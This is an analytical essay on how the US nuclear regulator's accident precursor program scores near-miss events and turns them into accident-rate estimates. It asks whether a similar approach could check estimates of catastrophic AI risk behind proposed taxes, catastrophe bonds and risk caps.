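# Accident Precursor Programs as a Check on AI Risk Estimates

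## Why estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to check

An accident precursor is an event that completes only part of the path to an accident. For example, a nuclear plant might lose its outside power supply but avoid an accident because its backup generators start. Precursor programs collect such events and estimate how close each one came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run one since 1979. Engineers can compare its results with risk models of very rare accidents.

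People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe face the same shortage of accidents, and what firms pay may come to depend on their estimates. An ex ante risk estimate is a probability or rate of harm that someone states before anyone knows the outcome, usually from a model or expert judgement. A risk charge is a tax, fee, permit price or premium whose size depends on the estimated risk. The economic argument for such charges is that a firm that has to pay for the harm it imposes on others has a reason to impose less. Faivre and Cen (2026) apply this argument to AI in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They include catastrophic risk among the harms they review and list measurement as one of the main difficulties.

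AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives a worked example of a risk charge, in which an AI developer issues a catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a fund, the developer pays them every year, and they lose some or all of the money if a defined AI disaster happens. The yearly payment equals the expected annual loss plus a multiple of that loss, which rewards investors for bearing the uncertainty. With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of four to six, the developer pays 10% to 14% of the fund each year. Both parts of the payment are calculated from the 2%, but AI Frontiers describes the true probability as highly uncertain.

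Five years without a disaster would do little to show whether the 2% estimate is wrong, so an error could go unnoticed until the catastrophe. If any disaster would wipe out the whole fund, an expected loss of 2% a year means a 2% chance of disaster a year, and the probability of five quiet years is about 90%. If the true chance is 10% a year, the same formula should have charged the developer 50% to 70%, yet the probability of five quiet years is still 59%. If the true chance is 0.2%, the developer has paid ten times too much, and the five years will almost certainly be quiet.

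One way to check a risk estimate is to wait for losses, as insurers often do. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), if the law made AI companies carry broad liability cover, competing insurers would make only some effort to price the risk in advance and would mostly "wait and see". Car insurers can tolerate this because they see claims every day. But evaluation after the fact is no use when a single failure is irreversible, as the research group AI Futures Project explains in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group proposes a cap on risk instead of a charge, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors producing the estimates. It accepts that the scheme relies on the assessors being accurate.

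A regulator also cannot simply adopt the developer's view of the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that corrective taxes fall short of the best outcome because people hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. To resolve such disagreements, regulators and developers need evidence that both can inspect.

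### From an event tree to an accident rate

Nuclear engineers have worked on a version of this problem for half a century. Their main tool is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists the ways an accident can happen and multiplies the probabilities of the steps in each. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the NRC, reduces PRA to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

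Each accident sequence, meaning one path from a first disturbance to the accident, begins with an initiating event. Take the loss of outside power, for which Siu and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.05 a year. (The rate is an average. It does not mean that the plant loses power every twentieth year on schedule.) Suppose that two safeguards stand between the power loss and a damaged core. The diesel generators fail 1 time in 100. A steam-driven pump, which can cool the core without electricity, fails 2 times in 100 when the generators have already failed. An event tree sets out the branches:

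| After the loss of outside power | Calculation | Rate per year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | Core safe |
| Generators fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.00049 | Core safe |
| Generators fail, pump fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

Core damage is harm to the fuel severe enough that the radioactive material it releases could significantly affect public health if it escaped to the environment. The fuel does not have to melt. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year, which analysts calculate by adding up the rates of all the sequences that end in core damage. Here there is one such sequence, and the CDF is 10⁻⁵, or one accident per 100,000 reactor-years.

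Real models are much bigger. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 309 event trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. For US plants, Siu and colleagues found that recent estimates of core damage frequency ranged from about 4×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, with a median near 5×10⁻⁵.

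Parts of such a model are fairly easy to check. Pumps and generators fail often, so engineers can count the failures, and the NRC's component studies found that these counts generally agreed with the values in the risk models. Where early analysts had relied on expert judgement for the rates of initiating events, their estimates turned out too high, which shows that estimates made in advance can also err on the side of caution.

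The difficulty is in combining the parts. Multiplying by 0.02 in the last row is right only if the pump still fails that rarely once the generators are down. Suppose one in ten generator failures comes from a flood that also disables the pump. The pump's failure probability in that branch then rises from 0.02 to about 0.12, and the CDF becomes nearly six times higher, although each machine is as reliable as before on an ordinary day. The total also leaves out any sequence that nobody thought of. This problem looks worse for AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) states that for the most advanced systems, even the relevant events "cannot be fully enumerated."

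Siu and colleagues write that PRA generally deals with accidents too rare for the total to be checked against them directly. They add that one accident would not settle the matter either. An accident that follows an unlikely sequence does not by itself refute a risk model, just as rolling a twelve with two fair dice does not refute the calculation that seven is the most likely sum.

### How little a clean record proves

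Comparing a risk estimate with experience requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which events could have occurred. For power plants, exposure is usually measured in reactor-years. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per reactor-year, the Poisson probability of seeing none in n reactor-years is e^(−λn).

Wheatley and colleagues put the world's experience at about 15,000 reactor-years. At a core damage frequency (CDF) of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents over that time is 0.15, and the probability of none is 86%. If the true rate were ten times higher, the expected number would be 1.5, but the probability of none would still be 22%. An accident-free record of that length would therefore favor the lower rate by a factor of only about four.

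Setting e^(−λn) in the same formula equal to 0.05 and solving for λ gives almost exactly 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three. After n years with no events, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one event. A record of 15,000 reactor-years without core damage would therefore put the CDF below 2×10⁻⁴, a limit twenty times the 10⁻⁵ being tested. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 event-free reactor-years, which a fleet of 400 reactors would need 750 years to accumulate.

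AI risk estimates are also hard to check against a track record. The AI Futures Project offers, as an example, a cap on risk of 1% a month. One company would have to run for 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe before its record alone could show with 95% confidence that it had stayed under that cap. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant throughout, but the group expects the situation to change rapidly as companies train much more capable systems.

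### The accidents that did happen

The nuclear record includes serious accidents, which makes it more informative than a spotless one. The usual worldwide count is five core damage accidents at commercial power plants: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three units at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Wheatley and colleagues divide this count by 15,000 reactor-years to get an average of 3.3×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

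That rate is 33 times a CDF of 10⁻⁵. If every reactor had run at 10⁻⁵ and accidents were independent, the chance of five or more would be below one in a million. But the Fukushima accidents were not independent, since one earthquake and tsunami caused all three. If they are counted as a single event, the total falls to three, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 2,000. Either way, 10⁻⁵ is not a believable average for the whole history of the industry.

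A core damage frequency (CDF) of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is harder to judge. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, observe that this rate implies about one accident so far, whereas three to five occurred. They call the discrepancy worrisome but rightly warn that such small numbers are unreliable. Over 15,000 reactor-years at 10⁻⁴, three or more accidents would happen 19% of the time and five or more about 2% of the time, so the judgment depends on whether the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident or three.

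The estimate depends just as much on which accidents and reactors the analyst counts. Among the published estimates that Siu and colleagues compare, one from 2011 is based on eleven accidents, including some at early and experimental reactors, and gives a rate of 8×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Another is based on three accidents, with Fukushima counted as one, and gives 2×10⁻⁴. An analyst who looks only at boiling water reactors with two particular containment designs finds three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, all at Fukushima, which gives 2×10⁻³. Some analysts would leave out Chernobyl.

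Siu and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that dividing accidents by reactor-years makes sense only if the reactors are exchangeable, meaning that they have the same design and operate under the same conditions. In fact reactors differ in both, and risk depends heavily on details of the plant and its site. Operators have also made major safety improvements since 1979, often because of the very accidents in the count. The average therefore describes no particular plant today. Narrowing the group makes it more uniform but leaves fewer accidents to count. US light water reactors alone have had one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, and the resulting estimate of 3×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year has a 90% range from 10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻⁴. Most of the US plant estimates lie within that range.

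Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) defend pooled statistics in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They argue that insurers routinely price risks from pooled records, even though their clients also learn from accidents and improve, and that the history of the whole fleet still holds regularities an analyst can use if changes in the rate are handled carefully. This seems right for questions about the industry as a whole, such as whether its models have been too optimistic on average. Siu and colleagues themselves grant that a large gap between the worldwide statistics and the models should prompt modelers to re-examine their methods. But the argument does not extend to setting a risk charge, because the charge falls on one operator for what it is doing now.

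### Precursors as more frequent evidence

The event tree above suggests also looking at the steps that lead to core damage, which happen more often. In a fleet of 100 such reactors, core damage would happen about once in 1,000 years, loss of outside power together with failed generators about once in 20 years, and loss of outside power by itself about five times a year. A precursor is an observed event or condition that forms part of an accident sequence and makes the accident materially more likely.

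The 2011 tsunami that caused the accident at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded a nearby plant, Fukushima Daini. Wheatley and colleagues report that one of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and that the operators avoided core damage with its help and some outstanding work. In a count of accidents, Daini scores zero, the same as a plant where nothing happened that day.

Precursors can also expose the error in the flood example. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that if a model treats two failures as independent when they tend to occur together, precursors involving both will turn up more often than the model predicts. Inspectors who keep finding generators and pumps out of order at the same time, while the outside power is still on, have evidence against the 0.02 figure long before any core is at risk.

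*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI, in which forecast probabilities of AI disasters would trigger regulation. Because disasters are too rare to test the forecasters' accuracy, the forecasters would also predict more frequent events, such as benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster. Good scores on these questions would be somewhat reassuring. But a forecaster could predict next year's benchmark results very well and still be wrong about the probability of catastrophe by a factor of a hundred, unless we know how the events in the test can lead to a catastrophe.

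A related difficulty is that the power line's survival at Daini does not show how likely it was to survive. To say how close the plant came to core damage, an analyst has to estimate the probability of the steps that did not happen, and usually takes that probability from a risk model. This raises the question of whether precursors can test a model when a model is needed to interpret them, and whether AI incidents can test estimates of catastrophic AI risk when there is no agreed event tree to place them on.

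## How the US nuclear regulator scores an operating event

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program uses a risk model of the plant to account for the steps toward an accident that did not happen. An analyst marks the equipment that failed during the event as failed in the model, leaves the other equipment at its usual failure probability, and calculates the chance of core damage, which is the event's score.

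### Origins of the program

The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, was the first probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of commercial nuclear plants. The NRC formed the Lewis Committee to evaluate it independently. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the ASP program to the committee's 1978 advice that the NRC make more use of operating data. In particular, the committee wanted analysts to assess significant precursors as they occurred, using the same kind of analysis that the study had applied to hypothetical accidents.

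In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators did not recognize it, and their later errors led to core damage. An official inquiry concluded that both the industry and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC started the ASP program that summer. According to Sattison, people wanted to know how likely another such accident was, whether existing risk assessments could have predicted this one, and how close other plants had already come to one. He thinks the urgency of these questions steered the program toward scoring events one at a time and away from broader goals, such as ranking types of precursor by how often they occur.

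For the first report, published in 1982, reviewers went through about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and picked out 169 precursors. Their risk models were crude, with one standard set of event trees for each of the two US reactor types and four initiating events in each set. When an event did not fit, they drew a new tree for it. The program did not move to models of individual plants until its analyses of 1994 events, which used 75 models for a fleet of more than 100 reactors.

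In 1998 the NRC's commissioners approved moving the program to the agency's research office as part of a wider consolidation. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), they insisted that the study of operating events stay independent, especially from licensing. Otherwise the staff who had approved a plant could end up judging how dangerous it was. The program still runs, and the NRC released its latest report, the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in June 2026.

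### What the score measures

The calculation depends on whether an initiating event took place. If one did, the score is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability of core damage given that event. In the earlier example, the plant's generators fail 1 time in 100 and its steam-driven pump then fails 2 times in 100. When that plant loses outside power, the CCDP is 0.01 × 0.02, or 2×10⁻⁴. If the generators also fail during the event, only the pump is left and the CCDP rises to 0.02.

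The score stays at 0.02 even if the pump then works perfectly. An analyst who entered every success as a certainty would score every near miss as zero, since the core survived each time. Analysts therefore keep the failures as facts and treat the successes as outcomes that could have been failures. The NRC training lecture *Retrospective PRA* describes this as putting the usual questions of risk assessment in the past tense: what could have gone wrong, and how likely was it? The lecture also lists choosing which facts to hold fixed among the method's continuing technical difficulties.

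Often no initiating event takes place. A technician tests a generator, it does not run, and it turns out that it could not have run for months. The score for such a degraded condition is the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP), meaning the core damage probability that the condition added over the time it lasted. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that a plant's core damage frequency (CDF) is normally 2×10⁻⁵ a year, that it is 5×10⁻⁵ a year without one of the diesel generators, and that the generator was out of action for 94 days. Then

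ΔCDP = (5×10⁻⁵ − 2×10⁻⁵) × 94/365 ≈ 7.7×10⁻⁶

or about 1 chance in 130,000. Had the staff found the same fault after 12 days, the score would have been just under 10⁻⁶.

Because the calculation accounts for time in this way, an alarming mistake can receive a very low score. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee who closed the wrong valve while one of two parallel cooling trains was out for maintenance. The plant had neither train for four minutes, until the operator reopened the valve. NRC inspectors rated the significance of the error as very low.

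If a reactor shuts down while some of its equipment is already out of order, the analyst calculates both the CCDP and the ΔCDP and keeps the higher figure.

The NRC sorts the scores into classes. Inspectors use a color scale whose risk bands match these classes, and analysts often use the inspectors' color instead of scoring the event themselves.

| Score | Class of event | Matching inspection color |
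|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ or more | Significant precursor | Red |

The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress every year.

The threshold for initiating events is often above 10⁻⁶. It is the higher of 10⁻⁶ and the CCDP that the same plant would have if it lost its main feedwater (the water that normally carries heat away from the reactor) or its condenser and could not get it back. This rule is meant to exclude routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment works, but it also excludes some events that were far from routine. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, the reactor shut down, and one of the plant's two safety-related power systems had to run on its diesel generator.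 Hunter gives this event a CCDP of 6×10⁻⁶. Waterford's threshold is 1.8×10⁻⁵, so the event does not count as a precursor, although a degraded condition with a third of its score would. Adding up the precursors' scores therefore leaves out some risk from events like this one.

### From an event report to a score

The regulator scores events using licensee event reports. US law requires the licensee, the company that holds a plant's operating license, to report failures of safety functions and departures from the license's conditions, and Sattison considers compliance virtually complete.

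Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor to the NRC, screen the reports. They pass an event on if any of the following applies:

- The reactor shut down unexpectedly and there were complications, such as a loss of power to safety equipment.
- The shutdown involved one of a list of serious initiating events, such as a loss of outside power or a leak of reactor coolant.
- At least one train of an important safety system could not do its job.
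- The licensee itself put the CCDP or ΔCDP at 10⁻⁶ or more.
- A reviewer judges from experience that the event could have led to core damage.

The last criterion matters because the others cover only the kinds of problems someone has already anticipated. About 85% of reports drop out at this stage. Security-related reports never enter the program, so the precursor record leaves out attacks.

An NRC analyst then looks at each remaining event and can often dismiss it without a full analysis. The analyst can assume the worst about how long the equipment was out and how badly it had failed, and dismiss the event if the score is still below the threshold. The analyst can also dismiss an event if the equipment would have worked. At Dresden in Illinois, technicians discovered air in the pipes of an emergency cooling pump and declared the system out of service, but a later engineering study concluded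 that the air would not have stopped it from working.

For the remaining events, the analyst compares what happened with the NRC's model of the plant and changes the model wherever it cannot represent the event. This comparison can expose a fault in the model before the event is scored. *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (Hunter, 2025) analyzes a relief valve failure at the South Texas Project. Its changes to the model include a new figure for how many relief valves the plant needs for emergency cooling, a split between the valves' manual and automatic functions, and a correction to how the model treated room cooling for another system. Sattison points out that if analysts cannot place a noteworthy event on the risk model at all, the model may be inadequate.

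In the late 1980s and early 1990s, analysts could not score a large share of events with their models. The NRC's report for 1990 lists 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to score or had too little information to score. By 1997 the number of such events had fallen to zero. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models by the end of 2017 and high winds by 2020, but most of the models still don't cover internal fires or floods, so analysts have to estimate those risks separately.

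A generator failure at Sequoyah, a two-unit plant in Tennessee, illustrates the remaining steps. In September 2023, about four and a half hours into a 24-hour test of a diesel generator, an exhaust valve dropped into a cylinder and the staff had to shut the engine down. Hunter (2025), in *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator ‘1B’ During Testing*, first had to decide how long the generator had been unable to run for as long as required. It had passed its monthly tests all year, but those usually lasted only two hours, and the risk model requires a generator to run for 24. Hunter therefore counted running hours backward from the failure, across the earlier tests, until they added up to 24 on January 25. From then until the repair on September 29, a period of 246 days, the generator would presumably have failed before completing a 24-hour run.

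The analyst first calculates the risk as if the crew would do nothing to recover what had failed, and then considers what they could have done. The NRC gives credit for a backup system or procedure only if it was in place at the time. Under the guidance for licensees, for example, a licensee who wants credit for a spare feedwater pump has to show that written procedures for it existed, that the operators had trained on it, that they would have had enough time, and that using it would not have interfered with other repairs. At Sequoyah, Hunter allowed for repair of a failed generator only in the first hour of a total power loss, because after that the crew would have turned to setting up portable emergency equipment.

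The ΔCDP was 1.2×10⁻⁵ for Unit 1 and 4.5×10⁻⁶ for Unit 2, which could have used the same generator. The single failure therefore counts as two precursors. Uncertainty in the model's failure rates gives the Unit 1 score a 90% range of 2×10⁻⁶ to 3.5×10⁻⁵, a factor of about 17.

A sensitivity analysis then tests whether the conclusion still holds when the doubtful assumptions are changed. Counting running hours backward assumes that the damage built up steadily, and nobody knows whether it did. But Unit 1's score would fall below the precursor threshold only if the generator had been out for less than 30 days. Hunter also had to guess how often one cause would disable generators at both units. An initial review of 372 recorded failures with a shared cause found only 10 that affected similar equipment at neighboring units around the same time, so Hunter cut the model's figure for this to a tenth.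 Removing the possibility lowered the score by only 6%. The model's treatment of fires was more troublesome because it relied on a 1995 study that may understate one of the main fire scenarios. Hunter left it unchanged because a correction was unlikely to move the event into the significant class.

Competent analysts can disagree by more than these tests suggest. Before the ASP analysis, other NRC staff had estimated that the engine failure raised Unit 1's CDF by 2.7×10⁻⁵ a year, while the licensee's estimate was in the 10⁻⁶ range. The NRC staff's estimate was somewhere between three and 27 times the licensee's.

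A second analyst and the branch chief review every evaluation, including those that come out below the threshold, and senior managers also review the precursors. The licensee then has 30 days to comment. Until 2024, licensees could comment only on scores of 10⁻⁴ or more, but they now see every precursor analysis in draft. They have access to the NRC's model of their own plant, so they can rerun the calculation, and they must support any objection with documents. This is close to the shared evidence that a regulator and an AI developer would need in a dispute over a risk charge, though it does not end the disputes. The NRC's lecture lists the resources spent arguing about models and results as a practical problem with this kind of analysis.

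The NRC publishes the finished analyses in a public database, which its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes.

### When failures overlap

Two modest faults can be dangerous together, so analysts also check what else was out of order at the time. They call overlapping failures "windowed" events. Suppose a generator fails its monthly test, and the staff work out that it had been broken since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was down for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had neither generator during those days. The analyst scores the five days with both generators out and the rest of the month with one out, then adds the two results.

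The model already includes some overlap through its assumption that a generator will be down for testing or maintenance about 1.5% of the time, or some 32 hours in three months. If one generator is broken for three months and the other is in maintenance for 15 hours of that time, the ordinary calculation is enough, and counting the overlap separately could count it twice.

The South Texas valve became a clear precursor only because of other events. If the normal ways of cooling the reactor failed, operators would, as a last resort, use the valve to release steam while pumping in fresh water. In October 2024 it would not open from the control room. A loose electrical connection had kept its manual control from working since November 2021.

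Hunter first calculated a ΔCDP of 5.6×10⁻⁷ for the valve, below the threshold. The NRC's model of the plant did not include fires, so Hunter used the licensee's fire assessment. In that assessment, fires cause core damage at a rate of 6.3×10⁻⁷ a year, and losing the valve multiplies the rate by 1.78. The extra risk over a year is 0.78 × 6.3×10⁻⁷, or 4.9×10⁻⁷, which brought the total to about the threshold. Six other events and equipment failures that overlapped with the valve failure, including one in which two chillers for safety equipment were out of service together for about a day, added 1.4×10⁻⁶. The sum is about 2.5×10⁻⁶, which the NRC reports as 3×10⁻⁶.

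The valve had been faulty for three years, but NRC guidance caps the duration of a degraded condition at one year. Without the cap, the first figure alone would have been roughly 1.7×10⁻⁶. The cap makes sense if the aim is to compare events within a year, but it underweights the faults that stay hidden longest.

Analysts will also miss some overlaps. They search the plant's other event reports for at most a year back, and they do not redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals a second failure. A more serious gap is that licensees usually do not have to report the failure of a single train in a system that has several. This makes it harder to notice failures that tend to coincide, like those in the flood example. Inspection reports and conversations with NRC regional staff fill part of this gap.

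### Inspection findings in place of a separate analysis

Since 2006 the ASP program has often adopted the result of another NRC process. When inspectors find that a licensee did something wrong, such as skipping a maintenance step, NRC staff estimate the resulting risk and give the finding a color. If that estimate covers everything that was out of order at the time, the ASP program uses the color as its official result. Analysts normally make their own calculation if the reactor shut down, the licensee was not at fault, or there was an overlapping failure that the staff's estimate left out.

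This avoids doing the work twice, but a color is an imprecise score. White covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, so two White findings can differ almost tenfold.

Another difference is that inspection findings concern what the licensee did wrong, while the ASP program covers everything that was out of order, including bad luck and planned maintenance. When an electrical fault started a fire at the Robinson plant in South Carolina in 2010, the reactor shut down and lost both its main feedwater and the cooling for its pump seals. NRC staff estimated a CCDP of 4×10⁻⁵ when deciding how large an inspection team to send. The inspectors issued two White findings, for poor training and poor procedures, and five Green ones. The ASP analysis of the whole event gave a CCDP of 4×10⁻⁴, which is at least two classes higher than the colors of the findings would suggest.

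The number of precursors can therefore change when inspection rules change, even if the plants stay the same. LexBlog reports that the NRC has approved the most substantial revisions to its reactor oversight since 2000, including changes to how inspectors screen their findings. If fewer faults receive a White rating as a result, the precursor count could fall without any gain in safety, unless ASP analysts count the excluded faults themselves.

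### The scores of some well-known events

Actual scores range over more than five orders of magnitude.

| Event | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, cable fire | March 1975 | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, loss of instruments and feedwater | March 1978 | 0.3 |
| Davis-Besse, both emergency feedwater pumps inoperable | December 1977 | 3×10⁻² |
| Davis-Besse, degraded reactor vessel head | February 2002 | 6×10⁻³ |
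| Davis-Besse, stuck-open relief valve | September 1977 | 10⁻³ |
| Duane Arnold, loss of outside power in a windstorm | August 2020 | 8×10⁻⁴ |
| Sequoyah 1, failed diesel generator | September 2023 | 10⁻⁵ |
| South Texas 1, relief valve and overlapping failures | October 2024 | 3×10⁻⁶ |

The Browns Ferry fire in Alabama began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks around cables that passed through a wall. The fire burned the control cables of two reactors, and Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling. The operators kept the core covered with pumps meant for other purposes. The score of 0.4 means that the NRC calculated a 40% chance of core damage, though specialists have disputed the figure.

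At Rancho Seco in California, a power supply for the plant's instruments failed, which cut off the main feedwater and shut down the reactor. The instruments also falsely showed enough water in the steam generators, which carry heat out of the reactor. The operators believed the readings and were slow to open the emergency water supply, so the steam generators boiled dry.

The 2002 event at Davis-Besse in Ohio was a degraded condition. Leaking, cracked nozzles had damaged the head of the reactor vessel. The analysts combined this damage with other defects found on different dates, including a screen that might have clogged and pumps that might have failed when the plant needed them to replace lost coolant. The NRC has identified only four significant precursors since the beginning of 1987, and this is the most recent.

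The entry for September 1977 may be the most instructive. A false signal at Davis-Besse cut the supply of feedwater, and a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open without the operators noticing. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators there also failed to notice, and the core was damaged beyond repair. The Davis-Besse event was clearly a precursor, yet it scores only 10⁻³, a thirtieth of the score for the two faulty pumps found at the same plant that December.

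A 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage could be the right score for an event even if an accident of the same type followed, particularly if many plants share the weakness. But the score has not been stable. Analysts working in about 1982 scored the same event 70 times higher, at 7×10⁻², which would have made it one of the worst of the decade. It now barely qualifies as significant. The NRC attributes the difference to the models of the time, and acknowledges that the simplified calculations in use until 1992 may have exaggerated some risks.

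### Results for 2024

Licensees filed 165 event reports in 2024. Reviewers screened out 141, and analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at Waterford, where a generator had failed during a test and the licensee had not filed an event report. There was no event report for the Sequoyah failure either, so some precursors go unreported even under a strict legal duty to report.

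Eight of the ten scores came from inspection findings. Two of the ten precursors were initiating events, both at South Texas, and the other eight were degraded conditions, mostly involving diesel generators or their supporting equipment. All the final scores in Hunter's report were below 10⁻⁵.

From 2015 to 2024 the program identified 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period in its history. The NRC believes that the counts from the early decades are too low, because the program had no numerical threshold before the 1987 analyses and reviewers in the 1970s and 1980s tended to leave out failures of one train when another was still working. Later analysts found that such failures could score above 10⁻⁶. This strengthens the case that precursors have become rarer, since the true fall would be larger than the recorded one.

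The recent trend in the precursor rate changes when the ten-year window moves by one year. The NRC found a statistically significant decline for 2014 to 2023 (p = 0.01), but Hunter found no trend for 2015 to 2024 (p = 0.6). Hunter takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. That may be so, but with about seven precursors a year, a moderate increase in risk could easily go undetected. Generator failures have become more common among the precursors, with 16 in the last three years, equal to the highest number in any three-year period.

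The count also gives a minor fault the same weight as a near disaster. Only two of the 74 precursors reached the important class, and both were losses of outside power. A windstorm caused the one at Duane Arnold in Iowa, which *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) scored at 8×10⁻⁴. The two account for about 65% of the decade's total precursor risk, so that total depends mostly on how well analysts scored them.

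## From scored events to an estimated accident rate

A precursor's score is a probability for one event, while a core damage frequency (CDF) is a rate per reactor-year. To compare the two, an analyst has to convert the scores into a rate, most simply by adding them up and dividing by the exposure in reactor-years.

Suppose a small fleet runs for 100 reactor-years and has three precursors, with scores of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 4×10⁻⁶. The scores add up to about 1.1×10⁻³. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 1.1×10⁻⁵ core damage accidents per reactor-year, although the fleet has never had an accident.

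### Why the sum approximates the number of accidents

If 1,000 reactors went through an event with a score of 10⁻³, about one of them would suffer core damage. The event therefore counts as a thousandth of an accident. Wheatley and colleagues put the argument formally. Each accident sequence *i* has a condition Cᵢ, such as a loss of outside power, without which it cannot end in core damage. The expected number of accidents is then

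E[accidents] = Σ Pr(Cᵢ) × CCDPᵢ

where the sum runs over all the sequences and CCDPᵢ is the conditional core damage probability once Cᵢ has occurred. A risk modeler has to estimate every Pr(Cᵢ). An analyst who uses precursors replaces each Pr(Cᵢ) with what actually happened, entering 1 for a condition that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Only the scores of the observed events remain in the sum.

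The plant in the earlier event tree loses outside power 0.05 times a year, and each loss has a CCDP of 2×10⁻⁴. In 1,000 reactor-years, a fleet of such plants would lose power about 50 times. The CCDPs of those 50 losses add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the same CDF that the event tree gave. If the fleet actually lost power 150 times, the estimate would be 3×10⁻⁵, and the modelers would know that their rate for power losses was too low.

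An error in the other part of the model is harder to see. If the generators fail 1 in 10 times instead of the assumed 1 in 100, the 50 power losses still score 2×10⁻⁴ each, because the analyst takes that figure from the model. The mistake shows up only when generators fail during the events or in tests. The sum is therefore partly a measurement and partly repeats the model's assumptions.

The formula also requires each accident to pass through exactly one of the scored conditions. Real accidents pass through several.

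### Counting the same danger three times

The simplest accident needs an initiating event A and the failure of a single safeguard B. If A happens at a rate of *a* per year and B fails with probability *b*, the true accident rate is *ab*. An analyst who gives every A a score of *b* gets a total of about *ab* per year. B is also out of action for a fraction *b* of the time, during which the plant would have accidents at rate *a*, so scoring every period without B adds another *ab*. Scoring the accidents themselves at 1 adds *ab* again, bringing the total to about 3*ab*.

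Suppose each plant loses outside power an average of 0.05 times a year, and its only protection is a generator that is unavailable 1% of the time. These plants should have five accidents in 10,000 reactor-years.

| What the analyst scores | Amount | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power losses in which the generator worked | 495 events | 0.01 each | 4.95 |
| Periods without a generator | 100 reactor-years | 0.0495 per reactor-year | 4.95 |
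| Accidents | 5 events | 1 each | 5 |
| Total | | | 14.9 |

Each row is a reasonable estimate of the five accidents, but adding the rows together gives a rate of about 1.5×10⁻³ per reactor-year, when the true rate is 5×10⁻⁴.

The overcount grows with the number of safeguards. With two safeguards, an analyst could score seven combinations: the initiating event alone, the initiating event with either safeguard failed, the accident itself, either safeguard out of action without an initiating event, or both out together. If all the failures are rare and independent, each combination adds the full accident rate to the estimate. An accident with *n* steps has 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations. Counting all of them is the worst case, since many score too low to count as precursors and others go unnoticed.

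In its first precursor report, published in 1982, the NRC scored both initiating events and failed safeguards. According to an NRC description of the method, when a safety system had failed without an initiating event, analysts estimated how many initiating events to expect during the outage and multiplied that number by the failure probabilities of the backups. They also calculated the chance of core damage for each initiating event that licensees reported. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) recall in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, the program's report on 1980 and 1981, that some reviewers objected to mixing actual statistics with conditional probabilities.

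Three Mile Island is the clearest example of such mixing. The NRC gives it a score of 1 because the core was damaged. Wheatley and colleagues object that this score leads to overcounting, because the relief valve could have closed and the same circumstances would not always end in core damage. The effect is large. Their own estimate for the United States lists the accident's contribution separately, at 2.3×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

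When a shutdown and a degraded condition coincide, the NRC keeps only the higher score. This prevents double counting within one event but not across events, as when one plant loses power while its generator works and another finds a broken generator without losing power.

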